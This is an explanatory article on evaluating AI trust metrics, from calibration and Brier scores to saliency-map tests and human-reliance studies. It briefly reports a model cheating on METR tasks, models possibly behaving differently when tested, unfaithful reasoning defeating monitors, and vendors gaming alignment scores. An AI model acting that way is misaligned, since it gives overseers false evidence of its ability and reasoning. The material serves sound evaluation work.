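When p, the chance that an answer is right, is above 0.5, 2p − 1 is positive, so raising the stated confidence q always raises the score. A model therefore scores best by claiming 100% confidence in any answer that is more likely right than wrong, and 0% in any other. Answers with a 55% and a 99% chance of being right would then both be given 100% confidence, and a radiologist could no longer use the confidence to decide which X-rays to check.

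Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. With both exponents at 1, a model's NetTrustScore is the probability the model assigned to what happened. *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (2021) gives that rule as its example of one that is not proper.

Wong and colleagues suggest raising β for medical uses, to punish overconfidence more heavily. But with β at 2, the overconfident model still scores higher, at 0.891 against 0.811. A wrong answer given with complete certainty already scores 0, so raising β can't lower its score, but it does reduce the credit a model gets for doubting its wrong answers. As long as both exponents are 1 or more, a model still scores best on average by giving full confidence to any answer that is more likely right than wrong.

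A model's NetTrustScore is higher if it is less confident in its wrong answers. All four networks in the table scored higher than their accuracy, which is what they would have scored with 100% confidence in every answer. Wong and colleagues call their metrics "by no means perfect" and propose trying them with better-calibrated confidence values. But lowering the stated confidence of the overconfident model above from 99% to the correct 90% would reduce its NetTrustScore from 0.892 to 0.82.

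The problem arises because the judge in the thought experiment looks at one answer at a time. To someone who knows an answer is right, 90% confidence seems slightly too low. But if ten out of a hundred such answers turn out to be wrong, 90% was the correct confidence to state.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

Calibration error measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its accuracy across groups of answers. The tester sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, for example ten bins of 0–10%, 10–20% and so on, and finds the absolute difference between the average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin. The tester then averages these differences, weighting each bin by its number of answers. If two models are each right 90% of the time, the one that always states 99% confidence has an error of 0.09, and the one that always states 90% has an error of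 0.

The choice of bins can change the calibration error. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 95% confidence, of which 80 are right, and 100 at 55% confidence, of which 70 are right. If the two groups are in separate bins, each has a gap of 0.15 between confidence and accuracy, so the calibration error is 0.15. If all 200 answers are in one bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so the error is zero.

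The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average of (q − y)², where q is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected value is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term depends on what the model states, and it is smallest when q equals p. The Brier score is therefore proper, meaning that a model gets the best expected score by reporting its confidence honestly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) uses this property to train language models. It proves that a reward built from a scoring rule is highest at the true probability if and only if the rule is proper. It also proves that combining the Brier score with a bonus for right answers encourages both accuracy and calibration.

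Calibration error does not measure how well a model's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A third model is also right 90% of the time, but it states 100% confidence on half its answers, all of which are right, and 80% on the other half, of which 80% are right.

| Model, each right 90% of the time | NetTrustScore (higher is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
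|---|---|---|---|
| Always states 99% | 0.892 | 0.09 | 0.098 |
| Always states 90% | 0.82 | 0 | 0.090 |
| States 100% or 80%, correctly | 0.84 | 0 | 0.080 |

The third model is the most useful because its user needs to check only half the answers. It has the best Brier score, but it has the same calibration error as the model that always states 90% and a worse NetTrustScore than the model that is always overconfident.

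The Brier score mixes accuracy with calibration, which is a drawback for a buyer because a model can improve its score by becoming more accurate without becoming better calibrated. A good score also isn't enough to settle a decision. *U-Trustworthy Models* (2024) describes a deliberately bad but calibrated classifier, built on simulated data, and warns that calibration error, the Brier score and accuracy could all make it look more trustworthy than a classifier that ranked the cases properly. A hospital that uses a classifier to decide which X-rays a radiologist reads first depends more on the ranking than on the exact percentages.

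ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used the Brier score to test 15 language models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. They asked each model for an answer and a probability that it was right. A quarter of the questions were ones that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. With four options, a model that guessed at random and honestly said "25%" would score 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than this. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and stated either about 25% or more than 80% on nearly every question.

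Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best score, 0.103. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105 with 70.5% of answers right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, at 82.7%, but ffrench-Constant and colleagues say it was not the best calibrated. The tie at 0.103 is weak evidence for that. Some other models were reasonably accurate but scored worse than honest guessing, which is better evidence that a model can be accurate without reporting its confidence honestly.

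The stated probabilities may also partly reflect how the researchers worded the request. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, and on the unanswerable ones models tended to give a probability of 25%, although they guessed correctly more often than that. A hospital might welcome underconfidence, but it would still need to measure confidence on its own cases, with the prompt its staff will use.

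### A trust score for one prediction

All of these scores describe a model's answers in bulk, whereas a radiologist has one X-ray in front of her. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, designed a score for the single case that ignores the classifier's stated confidence. It compares the new case with labelled examples, usually the training data:

Trust score = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class

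Suppose the new X-ray is at distance 2 from the nearest healthy training image and 6 from the nearest with pneumonia. If the classifier answers "no pneumonia", the trust score is 6/2 = 3. If it answers "pneumonia", the score is 2/6, or about 0.33, a warning that the image is more like the healthy ones. Before measuring, the method can discard a share of the outlying images in each class so that one odd or mislabelled image doesn't distort the result. The engineer can measure distance between the raw images or between the network's representations of them.

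This score identified right and wrong answers better than the classifier's own confidence did on five small standard datasets, with three types of classifier. The advantage shrank as the classifier became more accurate, and it mostly disappeared on larger image collections. Jiang and colleagues report little or no improvement on digits, house numbers and small photographs in ten categories, and an essentially negative result on photographs in a hundred categories. An X-ray classifier is closer to these image collections than to the small datasets.

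They also prove that, under certain assumptions about the data, a high score means the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low score means it probably disagrees. Agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer, though. If early pneumonia and a healthy lung look the same on an X-ray, even the best possible classifier will often be wrong, and a high score offers no protection against those errors. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) raises or lowers the classifier's own confidence according to the labelled examples nearby.

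*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026), a review of explanation methods for AI that reads tissue slides, recommends using trust scores to flag cases for a pathologist. It cautions that a new scanner can shift the distances, so each site needs its own threshold for each scanner. It also advises staff to check whether low scores coincide with known errors and with cases on which pathologists disagree, and notes that a trust score can be high when an artefact, rather than the tissue, drives the prediction. The shortcut that Zech and colleagues found in pneumonia classifiers would probably cause this. If most of the pneumonia images come from one hospital, a new image from that hospital may sit close to them because of its scanner, and a wrong prediction of pneumonia would then get a high trust score.

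Innani and colleagues also recommend the score for spotting cases unlike anything in the training data. The ratio that Jiang and colleagues define is poorly suited to this because it doesn't show how large the distances are. An image with distances of 2 and 6 gets a trust score of 3, and so does an image with distances of 200 and 600, although the second resembles nothing in the training data. A hospital that wants to catch such images should check the distances as well as the ratio.

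### Scores in hours

A trust score of 3 has no unit, and few people could say whether a Brier score of 0.103 is good. METR, a research organisation that tests the most advanced AI models, reports a more familiar-sounding number, the "time horizon". This is the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

To calculate a model's 50% time horizon, METR gives the model many tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each one takes a human. It then fits a curve that shows how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve crosses 50%. It does not measure how long the model itself works, which may be far less.

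On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%. A headline with the first figure gives a very different impression from a headline with the second. Few buyers would accept failure on one task in five, let alone one in two, and the horizon shrinks further as the required reliability rises. If the curve of success rate against task length has the usual S-shape and passes through both points, a rough extrapolation gives a horizon of about two minutes at 95%.

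The figure also depends on the tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, revised METR's task set, and the same model's 50% horizon rose to 5 hours 20 minutes. A correction that March lowered the values of recent models by up to 20%. These changes are modest for tracking progress over years, which is METR's main use of the measure, but they would matter in a contract that required a horizon of at least five hours.

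GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR reported on in June 2026, caused a much bigger problem because it cheated on some tasks, passing them by methods the testers did not allow. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating. METR calls none of these figures robust, and it had already warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. But the largest figure is also about 24 times the smallest because of a decision about scoring. A buyer needs to know about that decision more than about any of the three figures, since a model that cheats on a test may also take improper shortcuts in real work.

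The time horizon uses a unit that anyone can understand and compares models with people, but it is easy to misread because it provides little evidence about work unlike the test tasks. A horizon of several hours does not show that a model can read a chest X-ray, even though a radiologist may do so in a few minutes.

### Scores as grades

A grade is simpler still. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades how often a chat system gives harmful responses. (Developers also run behavioural tests of their own, for deception among other things, before they release a model.) Version 1.0, which MLCommons released in December 2024, puts thousands of prompts to the system in twelve categories of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm. Other AI models judge whether each response breaks the benchmark's rules, and the share that do determines the grade:

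| Grade | Share of responses that break the rules |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate |

The reference rate comes from smaller, openly available models. Four of the five grades therefore depend on how a system compares with those models, and only "Excellent" has a fixed limit. Suppose 4% of the reference models' responses break the rules. A system with a rate of 2.5% gets "Good". If MLCommons later switched to better reference models, with a rate of 1%, the same system would drop to "Fair" without having changed. A buyer who compares grades from different years has to check that the reference was the same.

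A comparison with other models also cannot show whether a model is acceptable, although the word "Good" suggests that it is. A 2.5% rate of bad responses might be tolerable in a tool for drafting advertisements but not in a service for teenagers in distress. Ordinary users would also see a different rate, because the prompts are designed to draw out bad responses. A buyer would learn more from the percentage and the reference rate than from the word "Good". At the top of the scale, where the limit is one bad response in a thousand, the number of prompts also starts to matter, because rare failures are hard to count.

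### When the model changes

Companies often keep a product's name when they replace the model behind it, and buyers may apply the old model's score to the new one. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, tested whether buyers can safely do this. They ran the same five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety on twelve openly available chat models, three successive generations from each of four families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). Each test had 200 items, which they presented with three different prompts.

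Scores moved up or down by an average of 8.0 percentage points from one model generation to the next. To see how much of this could be noise, Fan and colleagues simulated models whose true scores never changed. The simulated scores moved by an average of 2.2 points, so the observed changes were 3.6 times as large. The observed average stayed between 6.4 and 9.4 points when any one test or model family was left out. It was still 7.7 points where model size stayed the same, so increases in size don't explain all of the change.

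Of the 40 changes in score from one model generation to the next, 19 were declines. On the truthfulness test, the Qwen models rose from 42.5% to 51.3% and then fell to 24.7%. A company that had chosen the second generation for its truthfulness and upgraded without retesting would have been relying on a score about twice as high as the new model's. The Mistral models stayed between 50.0% and 51.2% on the same test, but a company would have had to test them to know that.

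The size of these changes may be different for other models or tests. Fan and colleagues tested only models with at most 12 billion parameters, run in compressed form, and none that companies offer only through their own services. Four of the five tests were altered versions of the published ones, and two of those used labels generated by a simple rule. Each test used the same 200 items for every model, and a different 200 might have given a different average. The two changes within each family both involve the middle generation, so an unusual model in that generation would affect both.

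Some of the change in scores may come from the test format. For one of the three prompts, models had to reason before answering, and the researchers took the last option letter in the response as the answer. They cut every response off at 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words, so a newer model that reasons at greater length could lose marks because it ran out of room. This would weaken the claim that the models became less truthful or less fair. Even then, a buyer who assumed the old scores still held would be wrong about the test result.

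Fan and colleagues conclude only that a published score should name the exact model version and the test date, and that anyone relying on the score should test the model again after each substantial release. They do not recommend a fixed interval in months because their data track releases rather than time.

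## Experiments that test the scores themselves

Researchers can test whether a score measures what people take it to measure by changing one thing whose effect they already know and checking that the score responds as it should. Testing the same model again shows only whether its score has changed. If researchers erase what a classifier has learned, its saliency maps should change. If they train a classifier to rely on a hospital's tag, its maps should highlight the tag. If they change only how they calculate the score, the conclusions drawn from it should stay roughly the same.

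### Scrambling what the model has learned

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned settings of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting with the output layer. After each step they made a new saliency map and compared it with the original. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the false labels but could only guess on new images. If a method gives such a network the same map as a properly trained one, the map cannot explain how images relate to their labels.

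Two popular methods failed. Guided Backpropagation, which traces the answer back through the network and keeps only the positive influences, produced nearly the same map no matter how many layers the researchers had scrambled. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies that map by a Grad-CAM map. Neither method would help anyone find a fault in a model, because the map would look the same without the fault. Vanilla Gradients and Grad-CAM passed, and Bang and colleagues later used both to compute explanation alignment.

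The result for Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradients as an image brightens from black to normal, was less clear. Its map still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of layers. A person looking at the map could easily have missed that its plus and minus signs, which mark evidence for and against the answer, were by then unrelated to the original ones.

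The outline remains because Integrated Gradients and several related methods roughly multiply each pixel's value by its gradient. In an image of a white digit on a black background, the black pixels have a value of 0, so their importance is 0 whatever the network has learned, and the map still shows the shape of the digit. On such images, these methods would score close to 100% on the Pointing Game even for an untrained network, because the pixel rated most important could only be on the digit.

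Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in an image without using a model. Its output closely resembled some of the saliency maps. A radiologist who saw a lung outlined this way might believe the classifier had examined the lung.

Later work made failures of the test harder to interpret. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained networks to name only one of them. Guided Backpropagation also passed on these images. Its map highlighted the object that determined the label, and looked different for a random network. The result therefore depends on the images as well as the method, so a hospital should ask for a result on X-rays. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all methods that leave gradients unmodified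 respond to scrambling. Researchers still use the test to check new methods, as *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) does for its own maps.

### Planting a flaw

A map can depend on the model and still fail to expose a fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested for this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) by deliberately training flawed classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. They added a misleading clue (a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background) to one class in the training data. For example, every hand X-ray of a child before puberty might carry the tag "MGH".

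To confirm that a model had learned the clue, the researchers added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They called the model flawed if it then reassigned more than 85% of these images to the class that went with the clue, and sound if it reassigned fewer than 10% for every clue.

They then measured how similar the maps were, on a scale where 1 means identical and two random images score far below 0.1. On hand X-rays with the tag, the flawed model's maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, so a tester who already suspected the tag could have confirmed it. But the sound model's maps also scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the ideal map, although this model ignored the tag. On the photographs of dogs, the maps from Vanilla Gradients matched the ideal slightly better for the sound model (0.76) than for the flawed one (0.71), so a tester who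 relied on these maps alone might have rejected the wrong model. No method reliably revealed the blurred background.

A tester who does not know about the clue may have no images that contain it, so the researchers compared the maps of flawed and sound models on clean images. For three of the four saliency methods, the similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42, which they count as roughly weak. The maps differed, but a tester could not tell from the difference what was wrong. She would also rarely have a sound version of the same model for comparison.

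The study also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Participants who had not been warned that the model might rely on a misleading clue gave the flawed model a median of 4 when they saw only its predictions, and 3 when they also saw any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. Even among participants who had been warned, only one kind of explanation, TCAV, brought the median down to 2. TCAV measures how much a model's answer depends on a concept that the tester has named in advance, such as "tag".

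Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the maps might contain information that people cannot see. For each clue, they trained 100 flawed and 100 sound models on images of simple shapes. They then trained a separate program to tell from a map whether the model behind it was flawed, using maps from 70 models of each kind. On maps from the remaining models, the program was right 80% of the time when the clue was a small square, 83% when it was a stripe and 72% when it was added noise, where guessing would give 50%. It was right 84 to 90% of the time even on images without the clue, provided they came from the class that had carried the clue in training.

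This is good evidence that a hidden flaw leaves traces in the maps. It is less useful to a buyer, because the program learned from 70 models with the same flaw, and someone who can build such models already knows the flaw. Cardozo and colleagues also found a weakness in the similarity measure from the earlier study. Maps of pure noise scored 0.965 for revealing a known clue, close to the 1.000 of a perfect explanation. This is a reason to give more weight to the comparisons between flawed and sound models, and to the experiment with people, than to any single similarity figure.

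### Why explanation alignment did better

Bang and colleagues claim that explanation alignment can reveal a bias nobody has named, which seems to contradict these results, but they tested their score on an easier task. Every digit in their test had a coloured box beside it, and every portrait showed a person's hair, so the maps could highlight the misleading clue on any test image. The hardest condition in the 2022 study used images without the clue.

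The score also uses a human mask, so a tester can tell from a low average that the top pixels are often in the wrong place, without having to notice anything odd in a map. The 200 participants, by contrast, had to decide for themselves what a map meant.

The type of clue also matters. Boxes, hair and blurred backgrounds all lie outside the mask. Boxes and hair are easy to see, but the saliency methods did not pick up the blur, so a score computed from their maps would probably miss it. The experiments also differed in how often they produced false alarms. In the digit experiment, the sound model's top pixel almost never fell on the box, while in the 2022 study, the maps for sound models often highlighted the tag. If that happened on X-rays, a sound classifier would get an undeservedly low alignment score.

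Explanation alignment can therefore expose an unnamed bias when the test images contain the clue, the clue lies outside the mask, and the saliency method responds to it. A hospital cannot assume that all three conditions hold. Suppose the vendor trained its pneumonia classifier on X-rays with a tag that the hospital's own scanners do not print. The hospital's radiologists outline the lungs on 500 local X-rays, and the classifier gets a high alignment score. Two years later the hospital buys a used scanner that prints the tag, and the classifier starts to label healthy patients as having pneumonia.

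### Training a model to produce better maps

In the experiments so far, nobody was trying to get a good score, but a vendor would if buyers required one. *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2023) tested how far training could move a chest X-ray classifier's score while its accuracy stayed about the same.

They started with a network trained to recognise 14 findings on chest X-rays. They then continued its training on 668 further X-rays, some of them with outlines that radiologists had drawn around the diseased areas. A network in training tries to reduce a number called the loss, and the researchers added a second term to it:

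Total loss = classification loss + α × map loss

The classification loss is high when the network's answers are wrong. The map loss is the squared difference between the saliency map and the radiologists' outline, weighted by α, which the researchers set to 1. One version of the network learned to match the outlines. For another, the researchers inverted the outlines, so it learned to produce maps that highlighted everything except the diseased area.

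The table shows the results on separate X-rays for atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) and for an enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widening of the central chest, which contains the heart). The hit rate is the Pointing Game score of the network's Grad-CAM maps, with the radiologists' outline as the mask.

| Condition | Version of the network | AUC | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | Original | 0.84 | 11% |
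| Atelectasis | Trained towards the outlines | 0.84 | 58% |
| Atelectasis | Trained away from the outlines | 0.83 | 3% |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | Original | 0.83 | 36% |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | Trained towards the outlines | 0.87 | 93% |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | Trained away from the outlines | 0.87 | 0% |

For enlarged cardiomediastinum, two networks had the same AUC, meaning they ranked patients equally well on these images, but their hit rates were 93% and 0%. A hospital that required a hit rate of 80% would accept the first and reject the second.

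The experiment cannot show whether training changed the evidence the networks used or only the maps. A network trained with the outlines may now use the right part of the chest, which would be a real improvement, or it may use the same evidence as before and only produce a better-looking map. Baniecki and colleagues conclude that a comparison with human outlines tests the model and the explanation method together, so it can't be used to judge the explanation method alone.

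When the researchers repeated the experiment with three types of network and four other saliency methods, the effect was not always as large, and accuracy sometimes suffered. A Swin transformer had an AUC of 0.724 after training towards the outlines and 0.723 after training away from them, but the share of its most important pixels that fell inside the outlines differed by 24 percentage points. In most other combinations the maps changed less. One network had an AUC of 0.759 when trained in one direction and 0.605 in the other. The researchers trained each network only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

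If a hospital makes an alignment score a condition of purchase, vendors have a reason to add a map loss to their training. They may do so in good faith, since teaching a network to look at the lungs sounds like good practice, but a high score would then be weaker evidence about the classifier. Keeping the test images secret would not solve the problem, because the trained networks in this study scored well on X-rays they had never seen. A better check is to cover the diseased area and see whether the classifier's answer changes. The hospital could also compute the maps with a saliency method that the vendor did not know it would use.

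### Changing the annotation and the formula

A vendor can also raise an alignment score without touching the model, by choosing a favourable way to calculate it. Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026), in *Unpacking the Evaluators*, describe each calculation as a "configuration" with five parts:

C = (e, g, m, v, τ)

Here e is the explanation method that makes the map, g is the type of human annotation, m is the measure of agreement, v is the form of the measure ("hard" or "soft"), and τ is the threshold, which only hard measures need. An annotation can be the whole region of an object, its boundary, a box around it or a single point near its centre. A hard measure keeps only the map's most important pixels and treats them all alike, while a soft measure uses the importance of every pixel.

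| Measure | Hard form | Soft form |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection-over-union | Pixels in both regions, divided by pixels in at least one | The same comparison, using importance values |
| Pointing Game | Whether the top pixel is inside the annotation | Share of importance inside the annotation, with high values counting extra |
| Energy-based Pointing Game | Share of the kept pixels inside the annotation | Share of all importance inside the annotation |
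| Background Energy Ratio | Share of the kept pixels outside the annotation | Share of all importance outside the annotation |
| Hausdorff distance | Largest gap between the kept pixels and the annotation | Average distance from the annotation to the map, weighted by importance |

The hard and soft forms of the Energy-based Pointing Game can rank the same two importance maps in opposite orders. Suppose an image has 100 pixels and the annotation covers 10 of them. Map A gives each of these 10 an importance of 1 and each of the other 90 an importance of 0.2. Map B gives 6 pixels inside the annotation and 4 outside it an importance of 1, and the rest 0. The hard form keeps only the top 10 pixels, so A scores 10/10 = 1 and B scores 6/10 = 0.6. The soft form counts all the pixels, so A's background adds 90 × 0.2 = 18 to the total and A scores only 10/28 = 0.36, while B still scores 0.6.

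To see how often this happens in practice, Karagoz and colleagues trained one classifier on each of four datasets: flat images of simple shapes, three-dimensional shapes, MRI slices of the brain, and CT scans of the chest. They made maps with four explanation methods, compared each map with all four types of annotation, and averaged the results over four measures. They left out the Background Energy Ratio because it is always 1 minus the Energy-based Pointing Game. For the hard measures, they kept the top 10% of pixels.

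For each explanation method, the study ranked the four types of annotation by how well the maps matched them, once with soft measures and once with hard ones. It compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ (not the same quantity as the threshold). Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when they are reversed. The average was 0.67 for the flat shapes and 0.42 for both the three-dimensional shapes and the brain scans. With four items to rank, 0.67 corresponds to one adjacent pair changing places. For the chest scans the average was −0.17, so the soft ranking did not predict the hard one, and the best-matching annotation changed for three of the four explanation methods. Only 50 of the chest scans in the test set had annotations, but resampling the images did not change the main patterns.

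The ranking of the explanation methods also changed. The next table shows each method's score with its best-matching annotation, in standard deviations above or below the average.

| Explanation method | Brain, soft | Brain, hard | 3D shapes, soft | 3D shapes, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 1.4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.7 | −0.8 | 1.4 | −0.5 |
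| Vanilla Gradients | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.3 |

On the three-dimensional shapes, Integrated Gradients came first with soft measures and last with hard ones. On the brain scans, Guided Grad-CAM came first with soft measures. It was one of the methods whose maps stayed the same when researchers scrambled the network in 2018. A method can therefore match human annotations very well while depending little on the model it is supposed to explain.

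Only part of the disagreement comes from the threshold. The hard and soft forms of the Hausdorff distance also measure somewhat different things, because the hard form works in both directions, from the map to the annotation and back, while the soft form works in only one. When the researchers varied the threshold from the top 1% of pixels to all of them, the Hausdorff distance changed most and the overlap measures changed moderately. The Pointing Game was stable, as it should be when it uses only the top pixel.

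Bang and colleagues had found that intersection-over-union and the Pointing Game ranked 195 models in nearly the same order. The two findings are compatible because Bang and colleagues compared models with the type of annotation fixed, while Karagoz and colleagues kept the model fixed and varied almost everything else. A hospital can therefore still compare two classifiers by their alignment if it uses the same configuration for both, but not by figures that two vendors calculated in their own ways.

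Karagoz and colleagues recommend choosing measures that suit the kind of map, reporting both hard and soft forms, and showing how the result varies with the threshold. Choosing measures to suit the map is sensible in research but risky in a purchase, because a vendor could claim that the measure with the highest score is the suitable one. The hospital should settle the configuration before it sees any results. Even then, the researchers state that a high alignment score does not establish that the explanation is faithful, that the prediction is correct or that the explanation helps anyone.

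### Explanations written by language models

Researchers can test a language model's explanation by changing the input and checking whether the explanation reflects the change. In *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) inserted a single adjective or adverb into a question. If the new word changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation should mention that word.

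An older version of this test counts how often the explanation mentions the word in cases where the answer changed. A model can get a perfect score by repeating the whole question in every explanation. Siegel and colleagues therefore measure the correlation between whether the word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it.

Suppose researchers insert 1,000 words, and 100 of them change the answer. A wordy model mentions 80 of these 100 and 720 of the 900 that made no difference. It scores 80% on the older test, but the correlation between mentioning a word and that word changing the answer is 0, because the model mentions 80% of both groups. A more selective model mentions 50 of the 100 words that changed the answer and 90 of the 900 that did not. It scores only 50% on the older test, but its correlation is about 0.35 and its explanations are more informative.

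The study covered 62 openly available models from eight families, with 500 million to 72 billion parameters. It used three sets of questions about common sense and everyday logic, with 20,000 insertions for each. Within each family, larger models gave more faithful explanations, mentioning more of the words that mattered and fewer of those that did not.

Half of the models had extra training in following instructions, and the other half imitated explanations written by people. Neither half was more faithful overall, and much of the difference between them was due to the length of their explanations. On one set of questions, the human explanations were longer than those the instruction-trained models wrote, and the imitating models mentioned more words of both kinds. On the other two sets, the human explanations were shorter, and the imitating models mentioned fewer. So a vendor could raise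 its model's score on the older test just by telling the model to write more.

Siegel and colleagues warn against reading too much into the result for larger models. If there is one natural way to answer a question, a capable model will probably use it, and will also have learned to write the explanation a person would expect, so the explanation is faithful by coincidence. Common-sense questions rarely produce the cases that matter most for safety, in which a model answers for reasons people would not approve of. The test also misses some faithful explanations, such as those that replace the inserted word with a synonym, and it counts a mention of the word even if the explanation calls it irrelevant.

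Other researchers insert a hint instead of a neutral word, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its explanation mentions the remark's influence. This is closer to the cases that matter, because the answer has a cause that the model's explanation would normally leave out. Siegel and colleagues cite 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues that found cases in which models' explanations systematically misrepresented the reasons for their answers.

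This matters for safety because some researchers propose checking models for misbehaviour by reading their written reasoning, which works only if that reasoning is faithful. The trend among models of up to 72 billion parameters does not settle whether it is faithful, because the test gave the models no reason to hide how they reached an answer. Siegel and colleagues suggest testing models that can get the best results only by using information they have been told to ignore.

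### What a passed test rules out

Each of these experiments can rule out one fault in a score. Adebayo and colleagues presented their 2018 tests as checks to run before using an explanation method, and they are easy to pass. For example, a program that turned a model's settings into a meaningless pattern of dots would pass the scrambling test, because the pattern would change completely whenever the settings did.

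A method that finds a planted flaw shows that it can find flaws of that kind. Researchers plant flaws they can describe and confirm, such as a tag in a known place, and these may be easier to find than accidental ones. A language model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. A failed test is usually more informative than a passed one. If a vendor's maps stay the same when an engineer scrambles the classifier, the hospital can ignore them, however convincing they look.

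The hospital can also use part of the 2022 experiment without any maps. An engineer takes 200 X-rays the classifier labeled "no pneumonia", pastes the suspicious tag onto each, and runs the classifier again. If 170 of the labels change to "pneumonia", the classifier relies on the tag. If none change, the hospital has ruled out this tag as a cause of false alarms on X-rays like these, but not other clues the classifier may have learned.

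## Experiments with people: explanations, trust and reliance

Even a faithful saliency map is useful to a hospital only if the people who see it make better decisions. To test this, researchers give people a model's advice, with or without an explanation, and record how much they say they trust the model, how often they follow the advice, and how often their final decisions are right. Many experiments record only one or two of these measures, and a result on one is weak evidence about the others.

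### Three measurements that can disagree

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, measured all three. Each participant worked through 30 problems with an AI assistant. They answered each problem alone, saw the assistant's answer and its stated confidence, and then gave a final answer. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. Recording the first answer distinguishes participants who changed their answer to match the assistant's, and so clearly relied on it, from those who had already reached the same answer alone.

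In one version of the study, doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. When a doctor's first answer differed from the assistant's and the assistant was wrong, doctors switched to the wrong diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. When the assistant was right, doctors rejected its diagnosis 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Raising everyone's trust would probably have led doctors to reject fewer correct diagnoses but accept more wrong ones.

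Suppose a radiologist and the pneumonia classifier disagree about 100 X-rays, and each of them is right about 50. Without saliency maps, she switches to the classifier's answer in 30 of the 50 cases where it is right and 15 of the 50 where it is wrong. Her final reading is correct in 30 + 35 = 65 cases. With maps, she switches in 40 and 25 cases, and her final reading is correct in 40 + 25 = 65. She now follows the classifier in 65 of the disputed cases instead of 45, and would probably say that she trusts it more, but she makes just as many mistakes. When there are only two possible answers, the effect of an explanation is:

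Change in correct decisions = extra right advice accepted − extra wrong advice accepted

An explanation that makes all of a classifier's advice more convincing leads people to accept more of both its correct and its wrong advice, so whether it helps depends on how often the classifier is right when the person disagrees with it. To help regardless of the classifier's accuracy, an explanation has to be more convincing when the classifier is right than when it is wrong.

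### What the meta-analyses found

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of 0.196 between a system's explainability and people's trust in it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.) This is weak by the scale in the paper's own results, although they describe it as moderate in the abstract. If the relationship is linear, differences in explainability account for about 4% of the differences in trust. Results varied between studies far more than chance would explain, and the reported variance suggests that the correlation could be close to 0 in some settings and close to 0.4 in others.

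The direction of influence is also uncertain, since people who already trust a system may find its explanations clearer. The analysis does not separate systems that deserved trust from those that did not.

Two other meta-analyses looked at whether people's decisions were correct. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues found only nine suitable articles for *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), and Haag found 27 for *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026). Both papers report the difference between two groups' average performance in standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals vary.

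| People with AI advice and explanations, compared with | Effect in 2022 (95% interval) | Effect in 2026 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| People with no AI advice | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
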